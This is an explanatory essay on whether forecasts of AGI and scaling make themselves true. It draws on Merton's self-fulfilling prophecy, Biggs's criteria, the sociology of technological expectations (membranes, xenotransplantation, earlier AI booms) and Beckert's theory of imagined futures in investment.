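# Do forecasts of AGI and scaling make themselves true? The sociology of expectations and performativity

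## What is a self-fulfilling forecast?

A self-fulfilling forecast is a prediction that helps bring about what it predicts. Sociologists have studied such predictions since the 1940s, first in banking and race relations and later in medicine, schools and financial markets. A newer application is artificial intelligence (AI), where the companies that build the technology also forecast its progress and present those forecasts to investors.

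Suppose a laboratory announces that it expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, within a few years. Investors believe it and provide money. The laboratory buys chips, hires researchers and trains larger models, progress speeds up, and AGI arrives roughly when the laboratory expected. Did the laboratory foresee AGI's arrival, or did its forecast cause it?

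This case is partly real. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AGI might develop, noted that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of its stock-market filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, while most other groups had expected too little. This record doesn't show whether the leaders' predictions helped cause the progress, because they would have been equally accurate if the leaders simply understood the technology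 better than others or if the predictions attracted the money that paid for the progress.

To call a forecast self-fulfilling is to make three claims: that people use it, that their using it changes what happens, and that the change goes in the direction of the forecast. If an investor quotes a forecast in a memo but then does exactly what she would have done without it, only the first claim is true. If she reacts to it in a way that makes it wrong, the first two are true but the third is not.

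### The bank run

The sociologist Robert Merton named and defined the self-fulfilling prophecy in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Such a prophecy begins with a "false definition of the situation". People who accept it behave in a new way, and their behaviour makes the false belief true.

Merton's illustration is an invented bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is solvent and can turn much of what it owns into cash quickly. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms others, and within two days the bank has failed. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so once enough depositors believe the rumour, their withdrawals make the bank insolvent. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He adds that the people who spread the rumour will afterwards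 point to the ruined bank as proof that they were right. Such prophecies are hard to detect because the outcome is the same as if the rumour had been true from the start.

Merton used banking as a parable, but he cared more about race. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left those workers with few jobs except the ones employers offered during strikes, so they broke strikes. In industries where the unions later admitted Black workers, strikebreaking virtually disappeared, which suggests that the exclusion had caused it.

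A forecast can also be self-defeating, meaning that it causes behaviour that makes it false. Merton mentions this possibility in a footnote and calls it the "suicidal prophecy". For example, economists found that the shares of small firms earned higher returns than those of large ones. Investors who believed the finding bought shares in small firms, and in later data the difference was gone. By acting on the forecast, these investors pushed the market in the opposite direction from what the forecast implied.

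### Two criteria and a test

Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the outset, and this is awkward when there is no fact yet for the belief to be false about. It would be odd to call a forecast of AGI in 2030 "false" in 2025. The sociologist Michael Biggs offers a version that avoids the difficulty. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets two criteria, a causal sequence and a misunderstanding of that sequence. The sequence runs as follows, with X as the believer and Y as the person or thing the belief is about:

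1. X believes that Y is p.
2. X therefore does b.
3. Because X did b, Y becomes p.

Let X be a teacher, Y a pupil and p "very able". The teacher believes the pupil is very able, so gives her harder material and more encouragement, and the pupil does well as a result. Step 3 requires the pupil to actually improve. If she performs as before and the teacher merely thinks she has improved, the teacher is showing confirmation bias and the belief has not fulfilled itself.

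The other criterion is that at least some of those involved misunderstand what caused what. Teacher and pupil assume that the pupil was gifted from the start, that the teacher noticed, and that her marks then showed it. Sometimes this kind of account is correct. Biggs calls such a case an "inductively derived prophecy", in which the belief is based on facts and the outcome would have been the same whatever anyone believed. For example, morphine relieves pain in patients who expect it to, but it would relieve their pain anyway. Because such cases are common, people in a self-fulfilling prophecy make a reasonable mistake when they take it for one of these.

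We can tell a self-fulfilling belief from an accurate observation by asking whether the outcome would change if only the belief were different. If the pupil would have done worse had the teacher thought her mediocre, the teacher's belief affected her performance. If she would have done just as well, the teacher had only observed a fact. This test doesn't require knowing what the pupil was "really" like beforehand, which is why Biggs speaks of beliefs that are false *or arbitrary*. A belief is arbitrary in this sense if a different belief would have produced a different reality.

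The test also rules out some cases that look convincing, and Biggs uses it to question part of Merton's own account of race. Whites denied Black children a decent education and said they did so because the children were less intelligent. If that belief was only an excuse for hostility, whites would have denied them the education even after the belief was corrected, so it was not the cause. The requirement that people misunderstand the process rules out other cases, such as driving on the left in Britain. Drivers keep left because they expect others to, which sustains the expectation, but they all understand that this is how it works.

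If the laboratory's leaders and investors had believed AGI was fifty years away, and every technical fact had stayed the same, they would presumably have spent less and progress would have been slower. It is harder to say how much slower. A yes-or-no counterfactual test does not distinguish a forecast that moves AGI's arrival by a month from one that moves it by thirty years.

Misunderstanding is harder still to establish. An investor may know perfectly well that money brings AGI nearer, and may invest for that reason. Biggs suggests asking whether the outcome would change if the participants came to understand the real causal order. Depositors who understood bank runs might stay at home. It is much less clear that AI investors who understood their own influence would withdraw. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and a company that forecasts such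 a result while raising money to achieve it is announcing a plan as well as a prediction. On the strict definition many AGI forecasts may therefore fail to count as self-fulfilling prophecies, even where they satisfy the whole causal sequence. For the question of whether forecasts make themselves true, the causal sequence matters more. (The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "Barnesian performativity", the case in which using a model makes the world more like the model, is to Biggs another name for the same process.)

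### How strong are such effects?

Experimenters can measure the effect of a belief by inducing it in people chosen at random. The largest body of such work concerns placebos. Biggs reports the results in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individuals in a group differ. In ordinary clinical trials, where patients know they might be getting a dummy treatment, those who received a placebo reported about 0.27 standard deviations less pain than untreated patients, a modest effect. When researchers told patients that they were receiving an effective painkiller, the difference was 0.85, which is large. Biggs treats experimental results as a lower bound on the effect of belief, because firm beliefs have a larger effect than tentative ones and are hard to induce in an experiment.

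Teachers' expectations have weaker effects on average. Researchers picked pupils at random and told their teachers at the start of a school year that these pupils had unusual promise. The pupils later scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on intelligence tests than a control group, and about 63 percent of them beat that group's median, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. But the effect varies a good deal. In data from Michigan schools, moving from a teacher's lowest to highest expectation predicted a rise of 1.35 standard deviations for Black pupils, roughly from a C to a B+.

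These figures show that a mistaken expectation can have an effect, but they don't measure how often teachers hold one. Teachers' expectations usually match pupils' earlier results, and the effects of mistaken ones seem to fade over the following years instead of building up. An experiment with an online music site had a similar result. Researchers reversed the displayed popularity rankings, so the most downloaded songs appeared to be the least downloaded. Downloads followed the false rankings, but over time the very best songs climbed back up.

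An AI's forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly played a version of Newcomb's problem. In the standard game, a player takes either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that holds a small, certain prize. A predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. The AI in the experiment made the same prediction every time. When it always predicted "both boxes", players increasingly took both and its accuracy rose significantly. When it always predicted "one box", its accuracy stayed about the same. The payoffs may explain some of this, since a player who keeps finding the closed box empty has good reason to take both. Still, an observer who looked only at the rising accuracy would have thought the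 AI had some insight into the players' choices, even though its prediction never changed.

Bank runs, the original example of a self-fulfilling forecast, are one of the weaker ones. Biggs found clear evidence that runs could force sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but little evidence that they often destroyed sound banks. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) supports his finding with far more data, using the accounts of about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, of which more than 5,000 failed. Failures that involved runs were as predictable from a bank's published accounts as failures that did not, whereas panics that strike healthy banks should be close to random and so hard to predict.

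Correia and colleagues also examined how much was recovered from failed banks' assets. If a run had ruined a sound bank, the officials who wound it up should have recovered nearly enough to repay its creditors. Before federal deposit insurance, they recovered on average 52 percent of the assets' book value. Closing a bank may itself destroy value, so a poor recovery does not prove that the bank was insolvent beforehand. The researchers therefore estimated the share of failures in that period due to runs on weak but solvent banks under two assumptions they consider extreme. The share is under 8 percent if closure destroyed no value, and 22 percent if it destroyed a fifth of a bank's value. Government examiners at the time blamed runs and shortages of cash for less than 2 percent of the failures they classified.

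*Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), by the same economists, used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. Runs did hit strong banks, particularly after bad economic news, but those banks usually survived by demonstrating their strength, borrowing from other banks or temporarily suspending withdrawals.

This weakens one of Merton's own arguments. He pointed out that bank suspensions fell from an average of 2,276 a year around the 1929 crash to 28 a year in the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits. He took this as evidence that institutional change can break the cycle of panic. Deposit insurance probably did end most panics, but a suspended bank was not necessarily ruined, and the Depression had presumably removed many of the weakest banks by then. Historically, rumours more often hastened the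 closure of a bank that was already insolvent than destroyed a bank that would have survived, as the rumour does in Merton's parable.

A belief can also come true for a while and then fail. Biggs treats Charles Ponzi's 1920 scheme in Boston as a natural experiment, because the underlying investment could not have made money. Ponzi promised a 50 percent return in 45 days from trading international postal coupons, a business so impractical that he never attempted it. In January an agent persuaded seventeen people to invest about a hundred dollars each. Ponzi used later investors' money to pay the earlier ones, who told their friends and often reinvested. The sums invested quadrupled every month, and in July some twenty thousand people invested. Most did not ask for their money back even when Ponzi, under official investigation, stopped taking deposits. The scheme collapsed some weeks later,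 after a newspaper discovered that he had previously been arrested for fraud.

The first investors believed that the scheme paid high returns, and this was true for them because others believed it too. The belief that the coupons were profitable never came true, though anyone who judged the scheme in June by its record of payments would have thought it sound. "Investing in AI companies pays" and "AGI is near" are separate beliefs in the same way. Enthusiasm can raise a company's share price, and so prove early buyers right about their returns, without making any machine more capable.

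### AGI, timelines, compute and scaling laws

AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists definitions that range from doing most economically valuable work at human level to automating AI research itself. Forecasts depend heavily on which definition is used. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that labour would be fully automated by 2116. A loose definition also makes it easier for a forecast to seem to come true. If a company announces AGI by adopting a definition that is easier to meet, step 3 of the causal sequence has not happened.

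A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some stated milestone on the way to it, will arrive. Forecasters usually express it as a probability. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the best human researchers and no AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so it includes a guess about how people will behave, possibly in response to forecasts like this one.

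Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model, counted in operations. People in the industry also use the word loosely for the chips themselves. Money can buy compute, so a forecast that attracts investment can directly help produce the technology it predicts. Sarma and colleagues describe compute as necessary but not sufficient for capability, so this investment does not guarantee that the forecast will come true.

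A scaling law is a curve, fitted to past training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the compute used to train it. For a language model, error usually means how badly it predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. The curves have held fairly consistently, though a change in how developers build or train models could break them. They also don't predict which practical abilities a model with a given error will have.

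A scaling law therefore forecasts a relationship, and a timeline forecasts a date. It can be true that ten times the compute would lower the error by a certain amount even if nobody ever buys that compute, but a model that good won't exist by 2028 unless somebody does. Investors who trust the scaling law may pay for the compute and get a model further along the curve sooner, which changes the date but need not change the curve. Sarma and colleagues rate the two separately when they assess how robust various signals of AI progress are, by which they mean consistent and independent, but not necessarily accurate. They give the continuation of scaling laws a medium rating and specific dates a low one. Laboratories tend to combine the two when they announce that scaling will keep working and that AGI will therefore arrive by a certain year. Belief in such an announcement could bring that year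 forward without making the scaling law any truer.

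## How do promises about technology become obligations?

Investors, rival laboratories and governments respond when a laboratory announces that AGI will arrive by a certain year. No law obliges them to, but some behave as if they had no choice. Sociologists of technology developed an explanation in the 1990s, using examples such as industrial filters and television sets. They explain well how people use promises and how promises change what people do, but they say much less about whether those changes make the promises come true.

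The research began with a Dutch doctoral thesis, *Promising technology*, in which Van Lente (1993) claimed that people turn promises into requirements, so that engineers have to make a technology do what somebody said it could do. He made the case at three levels: a single research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. A small discipline called the sociology of expectations grew up around the idea and had its own Expectations Network from 2002.

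Sociologists of expectations try to look at the future instead of into it, as Brown and Michael (2003) put it in *A Sociology of Expectations*. They ask who says AGI will arrive by 2030, to whom, and what the listeners then do with their money and time, rather than whether the forecast is right. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, claimed that hardly any innovation proceeds without shared and shifting ideas about the future. They also thought that exaggerated expectations had become more intense in modern times. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, were not sure how anyone could measure that.

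### From promise to requirement

The process starts with an expectation statement, a public claim about a future technology that assigns roles to others and so calls for them to respond. Suppose a chemist says that a new filter could make sea water drinkable at half today's cost. The claim describes a filter, but it also gives other chemists something to develop, a water company something to test and a ministry something to pay for. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, compares such a claim to a script, in which the people named must play their parts for the story to succeed.

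The promise then shapes a research agenda, as a team treats the chemist's hope of "half today's cost" as a target. Whatever stands between the present filter and the target becomes a problem to solve, and people listen to anyone who proposes a solution. At Akzo, van Lente found that expectations shaped the research agenda and also protected the project. New technologies usually perform badly, so a manager who judged them only by current results would close most of the projects. Judging them by their promise gives them more time, but it also gives promoters a reason to exaggerate. Pollock and Williams cite the innovation scholars Geels and Smit, who argue that promoters set early promises high on purpose, to attract sponsors and win a space in which the work can continue.

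Other people then have to take a position. A rival water company can adopt the new filter, dispute the chemist's figures or do nothing, but once its shareholders have heard the claim, it has to justify doing nothing too. As Van Lente puts it, "by sketching a future, others will find reasons to participate". Some announcements are meant to put people off instead. Pollock and Williams describe suppliers of information technology who publicise their plans partly to make customers doubt a competitor's product. Customers who wait for the announced product don't buy the existing one, and if the competitor runs out of money as a result, the promise comes true partly because the alternative has gone.

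The ministry then funds a programme, a university appoints a professor and the company hires engineers. These people make promises of their own, usually more specific ones, and their funders check the results against them. If the results are good, promoters promise more, and if the results are a little disappointing, they revise the promise and ask for more time. Either way, the cycle repeats with more people involved.

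By this point leaving is hard, because the company has equipment it can't easily sell and the engineers have careers in the field. If every company abandoned the new filter together, each would lose only what it had already spent, but a company that leaves alone also risks losing the market to its rivals if the filter works. So each may stay because the others are staying, whatever its managers privately think of the chemist's figures. Merton's depositors also did what the others were doing, which in their case was leaving the bank.

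Borup and colleagues think a promise also binds the person who makes it, because that person becomes answerable for the result. Pollock and Williams agree only in part. They point out that some predictions reach so far ahead, and depend on so many technical uncertainties, that nobody could hold the forecasters to account, while shorter-term predictions may well face scrutiny. By this reasoning, someone who forecasts AGI in thirty years risks almost nothing. Forecasting AGI within two years is riskier, though a loose definition of AGI reduces the risk.

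Doubts work the same way as promises. Brown and Michael interviewed a biotechnology researcher who predicted that stem cells would run into the same obstacles as earlier medical breakthroughs. They point out that such a remark is itself part of the contest over stem cells, because it gives funders and colleagues a reason to stay away. A field can fail partly because respected people said it would, and the doubters then look like good forecasters.

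### Membranes in the Netherlands

Van Lente's best example of the whole sequence is membrane technology, which he and the sociologist Arie Rip described in a 1998 article. A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back. Dialysis machines use membranes to clean blood, and desalination plants use them to remove salt from seawater. In the late 1970s, people began using "membrane technology" as an umbrella term for this kind of work.

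An umbrella label lets a promoter combine promises. Someone who talks about "membranes" rather than desalination can promise better medical equipment and more efficient chemical plants as well as cheaper water, and can count a success in any of these as evidence for the others. A ministry may also find it easier to fund one technology of the future than many unrelated filters.

Smolders, a professor at Twente, was the leading promoter of membranes in the Netherlands. The Dutch programme that followed had 25.8 million guilders over eight years, or about 3.2 million a year. That was a large sum for a group of university laboratories, though small for an industry. The number of researchers in the field grew between 1983 and 1989. Companies had to decide whether to take up membranes, and X-Flow, the steelmaker Hoogovens and the oil company Shell were among those that did.

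Competition between two of these companies then changed what the researchers worked on. X-Flow made its membranes from polymers, and Hoogovens worked on ceramic ones. Polymer membranes are generally cheaper, while ceramic membranes withstand heat and harsh chemicals better. Each company had reason to advertise its own material's merits, which implied that the other material was inferior. Each wanted to answer the other in public, and researchers took their disagreement for a question about the technology itself. "Polymer or ceramic?" therefore became an item on the research agenda, without either company needing to intend it.

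Van Lente and Rip describe such expectations as a structure that exists on paper before people fill it in. "Membrane technology", for example, began as a phrase and a few years later was a field with a budget, specialists, suppliers and an ongoing controversy.

This is good evidence that people used the promise, and fairly good evidence that it changed what happened, since it is hard to imagine a national membrane programme before anyone had thought of membranes as a single technology. The claim that events moved in the promised direction is harder to assess, because the promise had two parts. One was that membrane technology would become an important field. A field consists largely of people, money and organisations, so it becomes important if enough people believe it is and join it. The other part was that membranes would separate substances well and cheaply. Believing this can lead people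 to fund experiments, but it doesn't determine the results.

### What would have happened anyway?

Biggs's test, changing only the belief, gives no clear answer for membranes. American chemists had made a practical desalination membrane by the early 1960s, long before the Dutch programme. If Smolders had kept quiet, Dutch companies might have entered the market a few years later because foreign competitors were there, or they might never have entered it. A comparison with a country that had similar science and industry but no promoter would help show which was more likely, but van Lente and Rip had no such comparison.

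Choosing a field that succeeded creates a further problem. Even if nine in ten successful technologies began with bold promises, we could learn nothing about the effect of promises from that figure if nine in ten failed technologies began with them too. That is quite likely, given how much promoters need the money. Studying the origins of successes can show how a promise might have helped, but not how often promises help.

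Brown and Michael cite work by Deuten and Rip, who found that people looking back on an innovation forget many of the accidents it depended on and describe its success as inevitable. People also adjust their memories of what they expected to fit what happened. Documents from the time are therefore better evidence than interviews with the founders of a successful field, who will describe more foresight than they had.

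Pollock and Williams object more fundamentally that if promises came true because people believed them, any vision could come true so long as enough trusted people repeated it. They consider this common interpretation inadequate because it ignores the content of a promise and the amount of work that went into it. Van Lente had called Moore's law, the forecast of steady growth in the power of computer chips, a self-fulfilling prophecy, but its success also depended on chips being physically possible to shrink. Pollock and Williams conclude that scholars can use the theory to distinguish successful promises from failed ones only in hindsight, and that they should ask why some promises have strong effects, some weak and some temporary.

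Later studies have reduced the bias towards success. *Biomass boom or bubble* follows a single technology, advanced biomass gasification, from before the excitement about it until after. In *Patterns of expectations for emerging sustainable technologies*, Alkemade and Suurs (2012) look for patterns in what people expected of sustainable technologies that were still competing with one another. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine compare several episodes of hype. These studies still leave out technologies that nobody promoted, which are the natural comparison but leave few records.

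One medical study suggests that innovators don't have to exaggerate to succeed. In *Sociology of low expectations*, Gardner, Samuel and Williams followed a team that offered deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses implanted electrodes, to children and young people with movement disorders. The team kept expectations modest and uncertain, and this gave the project momentum, as grand promises can. The study covers only one team, which already had a treatment to offer.

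### Promises that attracted money and failed

The best-documented failure in this literature is xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people. The idea had fallen into disrepute until new ways of altering animals' genes revived it. In the early 1990s a leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. The well-known obstacle was hyperacute rejection, in which the patient's immune system destroys the new organ almost at once. Several of the researchers, surgeons and regulators whom Brown and Michael interviewed some years later remembered believing that the rest would be easy once this obstacle was out of the way. Researchers made progress with hyperacute rejection but then found other immune barriers.

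By then, the promise had created many obligations. Kidney patients' associations lobbied for the technology. The drug company Novartis invested in the British firm Imutran. According to one interviewee, drug companies had an extra motive because every transplant patient would need medicines to suppress the immune system. The government's regulatory body included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because the promise at the time was about whole organs, not cells for treating the brain. Because of the expected benefits, regulators permitted experiments on primates that were among the most severe allowed under British law. One member of the regulatory body later told Brown and Michael that people had grossly overestimated those benefits.

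Novartis withdrew Imutran's funding almost overnight, just as leaked reports described how negative findings had been concealed. Brown explains the suddenness with an argument from van Lente. As problems accumulate, a technology's advocates have to sound more confident to keep their supporters, and this gets harder with each disappointing result until they can no longer do it. Outsiders have heard only growing confidence, so what insiders saw as a slow decline looks to them like a sudden collapse.

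The sociologist Kornelia Konrad gives another reason why bad news may have little effect for a long time. The results of a technical project are usually open to interpretation, and people interpret them in light of the expectations the project was supposed to test. A failed trial looks like a setback on the way to success while a technology is in favour, but after the mood changes, a similar result looks like proof that the idea never worked.

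Brown and Michael also ask who loses when a promise fails. An entrepreneur can gain from a rising share price within months and move on to a new field before anyone knows whether the technology works. Investors, patients and governments bear most of the later losses. In Iceland, the government encouraged the public sale of shares in deCODE, a company that planned to use the population's genetic data to search for new drugs, and many people put their savings into it. By late 2002 the shares had fallen more than 90% since listing. Brown and Michael conclude that very little restrains entrepreneurs from exaggerating. This seems right for those who can sell early, but less so for those whose money and reputation stay in the company.

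A forecast can fail without causing a collapse. Trial and Error, a science blog, describes a case from nanomedicine, where researchers hoped that tiny drug-carrying particles would leak out of tumours' faulty blood vessels and gather in the tumours. The blog describes the evidence for this effect as weak, but for more than two decades the hypothesis guided billions in research funding and helped launch dozens of companies. People acted on the forecast, with large effects, but this did not make the drugs work as promised.

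Technologies that seem to have failed can return. In Brown and Michael's interviews, the sceptical biotechnology researcher also said that gene therapy had more or less died, and wondered whether xenotransplantation might return in a "phase two". American regulators approved a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness in 2017, and surgeons transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient in 2022 and a pig kidney in 2024. The promises of the 1990s were badly wrong about timing and the difficulty of the work, but someone who wrote in 2003 that these technologies had failed was also making a forecast. A study that classifies promises as kept or broken therefore needs to specify the date by which they had to be kept.

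Business consultants' standard picture of such episodes is the "hype cycle", which the research company Gartner introduced in 1995. On this curve, expectations of a technology shoot up to a peak, fall into a trough and then climb to a moderate level as people learn what it can do. Rip calls this a folk theory, meaning that people widely accept it and use it to plan, although nobody has tested it systematically. Pollock and Williams object that calling it a folk theory overlooks the work that goes into producing such assessments. Gartner sells this advice to companies that buy technology, so the curve may influence which technologies get a second chance.

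Brown and Michael identify a circularity in the idea behind such curves. People take high expectations as a sign that a technology is young, then explain those expectations by its youth. Selection also explains why the curve ends in recovery, since technologies that never recover are left out. The curve is therefore not evidence that a disappointing technology will recover, or that an exciting one is about to disappoint.

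### Earlier booms in AI

According to the usual history, AI has had two "winters", in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, each after researchers promised too much and funders lost patience. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, examined documents from both periods and interviewed 25 UK-based AI specialists, mostly between 2017 and 2019, when money was returning to the field.

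Galanos finds the winter metaphor misleading. AI is a bundle of techniques and applications, and work on many of them continued while the label was out of fashion. Otherwise there would have been nothing to revive. The word "winter" also suggests that the pattern must repeat, as seasons do, but two cases don't show this. Galanos argues that hype tends to move from one social group to another instead of dying out, sometimes because researchers give their work a new name.

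Early AI researchers promised machines that would think like people, but their funders mostly wanted something else, such as practical benefits for industry or the armed forces. When the grand promises fell short, the field moved towards narrower applications that funders would support. The promise of thinking machines had therefore, for a long time, moved the field away from thinking machines. For judging whether forecasts fulfil themselves, the direction of this effect matters more than the fact that AI expectations attracted money and shaped research.

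In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project, a well-known ten-year programme that promised computers able to reason with logical rules and draw on large stores of knowledge. Other governments felt they had to respond, and in 1983 Britain set up the Alvey programme and the American military began its Strategic Computing Initiative. The Japanese researchers did build working parallel machines, but ordinary commercial computers were improving so fast that there was little demand for them, and the intelligent computers of the original plan did not appear. The announcement was a poor forecast, but it still succeeded in obliging other governments to take a position.

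Galanos's interviewees said that hype could harm their research, because people come to hope for or fear more than researchers can deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funds, and some fitted their proposals to whatever the government was keen on. Galanos contrasts these researchers with a more "romantic" type who wants to pursue AI as a science. The thesis can't show how common each attitude is, because it draws on interviews with 25 people from one country. It does show that a researcher can doubt a promise and still repeat it in a grant application, so public statements from a field are an unreliable guide to what its members believe. The interviewees also disagreed about what AI is, and some doubted that anyone could define it, which makes it hard to say when a promise about AI has come true.

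### Which promises come true?

The most obvious difference between the promises that people filled in and those they didn't is whether the technology worked, but people usually learn that only after spending the money. Some membranes already did their job when the Dutch programme began, and pig organs did not. Two of Brown and Michael's interviewees illustrate how hard it is to tell in advance. Both had seen xenotransplantation disappoint first-hand, but they disagreed about stem cells. A kidney surgeon expected stem cells to progress quickly because they faced no obstacle like putting a pig kidney into a human being, which he called unnatural. The biotechnology researcher expected them to fail in the same places as xenotransplantation. By 2024 surgeons had put pig kidneys into living patients, but nobody had yet grown a patient a replacement kidney from stem cells.

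A broad promise seems to survive better than a narrow one. "Membrane technology" covered many products, so no single failure could discredit it, and AI outlived two periods of disappointment for a similar reason. Van Lente's thesis gives an example from television. Japan and Europe both spent heavily on analogue high-definition systems, which digital systems then displaced. Sharper pictures did arrive, but most of the projects that had raised money on that promise failed. Breadth also makes a forecast harder to test, because a promise that can survive any failure predicts very little, and its promoters can choose afterwards which success to count.

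The danger of a promise may also depend on who believes it. Brown and Michael borrow MacKenzie's idea of the "certainty trough". People who produce a piece of knowledge know how fragile it is, and committed opponents have their own reasons to distrust it. The most confident people are those in between, who use the knowledge but didn't produce it. If so, a promise is more dangerous when the people with the money are users of this kind. Brown and Michael note that scientists who found companies don't fit this pattern neatly, since they know the uncertainties and still make confident claims to investors. They argue that these scientists change roles, speaking cautiously as researchers in the laboratory and confidently as entrepreneurs outside it. This is plausible, but a theory that allows one person to be both certain and uncertain is hard to refute, and their interviews were what they call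 a "small fieldwork snapshot".

These differences are not tested rules. They come from a handful of cases, most of which scholars chose after the outcome was known, and two of the standard examples of failure have since partly succeeded. There is better evidence that promises reliably create organisations, budgets and careers when enough people take them up, and that these can last for years without the technology working. AGI is a broad promise with many users, and companies committed to it would find it expensive to leave while others stayed. The record of membranes and earlier AI suggests that the field would survive a missed date, but it provides no estimate of how much the promise affects when AGI arrives.

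## Why do investors act on a future nobody can calculate?

Once a promise about AGI has spread, a company may feel obliged to respond without knowing how much to spend. Suppose a laboratory asks an investor for a billion dollars towards a new data centre. Her return depends on what AI models will be able to do in the 2030s, what customers will pay for them and how many rivals will sell something similar. She can't calculate the odds of any of this, yet investors make such decisions all the time. The sociologist Jens Beckert, a director of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies in Cologne, has developed a theory of how they do it.

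### From uncertainty to imagined futures

Beckert starts from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Someone who bets on roulette faces risk, because she knows the odds. Someone who launches a new kind of product faces uncertainty, because no earlier cases are similar enough to give her any odds. The argument of Beckert (2011), in *Imagined Futures*, runs roughly as follows:

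1. To choose between investments, people need expectations about prices, technologies, competitors and much else.
2. In important cases they can't calculate these, because the outcome depends on other people's choices and on inventions that nobody has made yet.
3. They decide anyway.
4. They must therefore rely on an imagined future, which they treat for the time being as if it were true.

Beckert calls this imagined future a fictional expectation. He offers it as an alternative to the economists' theory of rational expectations, which holds that individual investors' mistakes are random and cancel out, so the market as a whole forecasts correctly. If the outcome depends on inventions still to come, the mistakes need not cancel out. Investors who have all heard the same story about AGI are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

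Step 4 is the weakest. Investors who can't calculate the odds don't have to imagine a future, since they can follow a habit, obey a rule or copy their competitors instead. A pension fund may own shares in AI companies only because it invests in every large company in an index. Beckert accepts that people often cope with uncertainty in these ways, but he doesn't offer a general way to tell when they do so and when they turn to imagined futures.

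An investor also doesn't need to act as if AGI will definitely arrive. If a stake costs $1 million, and would be worth $100 million with AGI and nothing without it, she breaks even on average when the probability is 1%, so she can think AGI very unlikely and still buy. Beckert (2021), in *The Firm as an Engine of Imagination*, replies to a similar point that investors who spread their money over many ventures still have to judge each one. The investor here has to decide whether the chance is 3% or 0.3%, with no past cases of AGI to base her estimate on. She may still need imagination to arrive at a number, but she can invest because of a story without believing that it will come true.

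### Why "fictional" does not mean false

The comparison with fiction comes from the philosopher John Searle. A novelist who writes that a detective lives in London isn't lying, because she isn't committed to the truth of the sentence and her readers know it. They go along with the story, which the poet Coleridge called a "willing suspension of disbelief". Similarly, an investor who reads a forecast of a company's revenue in 2035 plans as though there were already a fact about that revenue, even though there isn't one yet.

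Beckert points out two differences between novels and economic fictions. Readers know a novel is invented, whereas a revenue forecast in a spreadsheet looks like a finding. Economic fictions also lead people to spend real money, so events can prove those fictions wrong, and investors who lose money revise their expectations.

A claim is thus "fictional" at the time someone makes it, even if it later turns out to be true. In *Imagined futures*, a 2013 journal version of the essay, Beckert adds that he doesn't mean fraud. Theranos, a blood-testing company that Beckert (2019) discusses in *The power of expectations*, shows the difference. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, told investors a story about the company's device that she knew to be false, and when a journalist exposed this, the company's value fell from nine billion dollars to nothing. Holmes lied about a device that already existed, whereas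 an entrepreneur who says that her device will work in three years may be honest but wrong. A single sales pitch can contain both kinds of claim.

Beckert also thinks people shouldn't mock economic forecasts for being wrong, because the future can't be foreseen and forecasts are "necessarily wrong". This goes too far, because forecasts can be roughly right and some forecasters do better than others, as the heads of AI companies did in Todd's comparison.

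### What imagined futures do

Shared expectations help people coordinate. Beckert cites a study of the Next Generation Lithography Workshop, where competing semiconductor firms compared their views on how the industry would make its future chips. None knew which technique would win, but once they had a common list of promising techniques, problems to solve and likely dates, each could plan its research around what the others would probably do.

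Imagined futures also motivate people. The economist George Shackle argued that we enjoy an imagined success in advance, which makes it easier to commit to an uncertain project, whether or not the project is good. The researcher Geny Piotti interviewed managers of German firms that had moved production to China in the mid-2000s and found that a general euphoria, encouraged by the media and chambers of commerce, influenced them more than calculation. Some compared it to the Gold Rush. The forecast changed where these managers built their factories, but many of the firms lost money, so events didn't move toward the forecast.

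Beckert's argument about innovation comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter. A new product exists at first only in an entrepreneur's mind. She hires engineers and buys materials as if she could already sell it, and this changes wages and prices before there is any product. Someone has to pay to find out whether an idea works, so Beckert considers hype a prerequisite for capitalist growth and not just irrational enthusiasm. In 2019 he cited discussions about AI as an example of people using an imagined future to motivate decisions in the present. AI companies now have paying customers. Their revenue gives investors evidence that people want the present products, but much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive.

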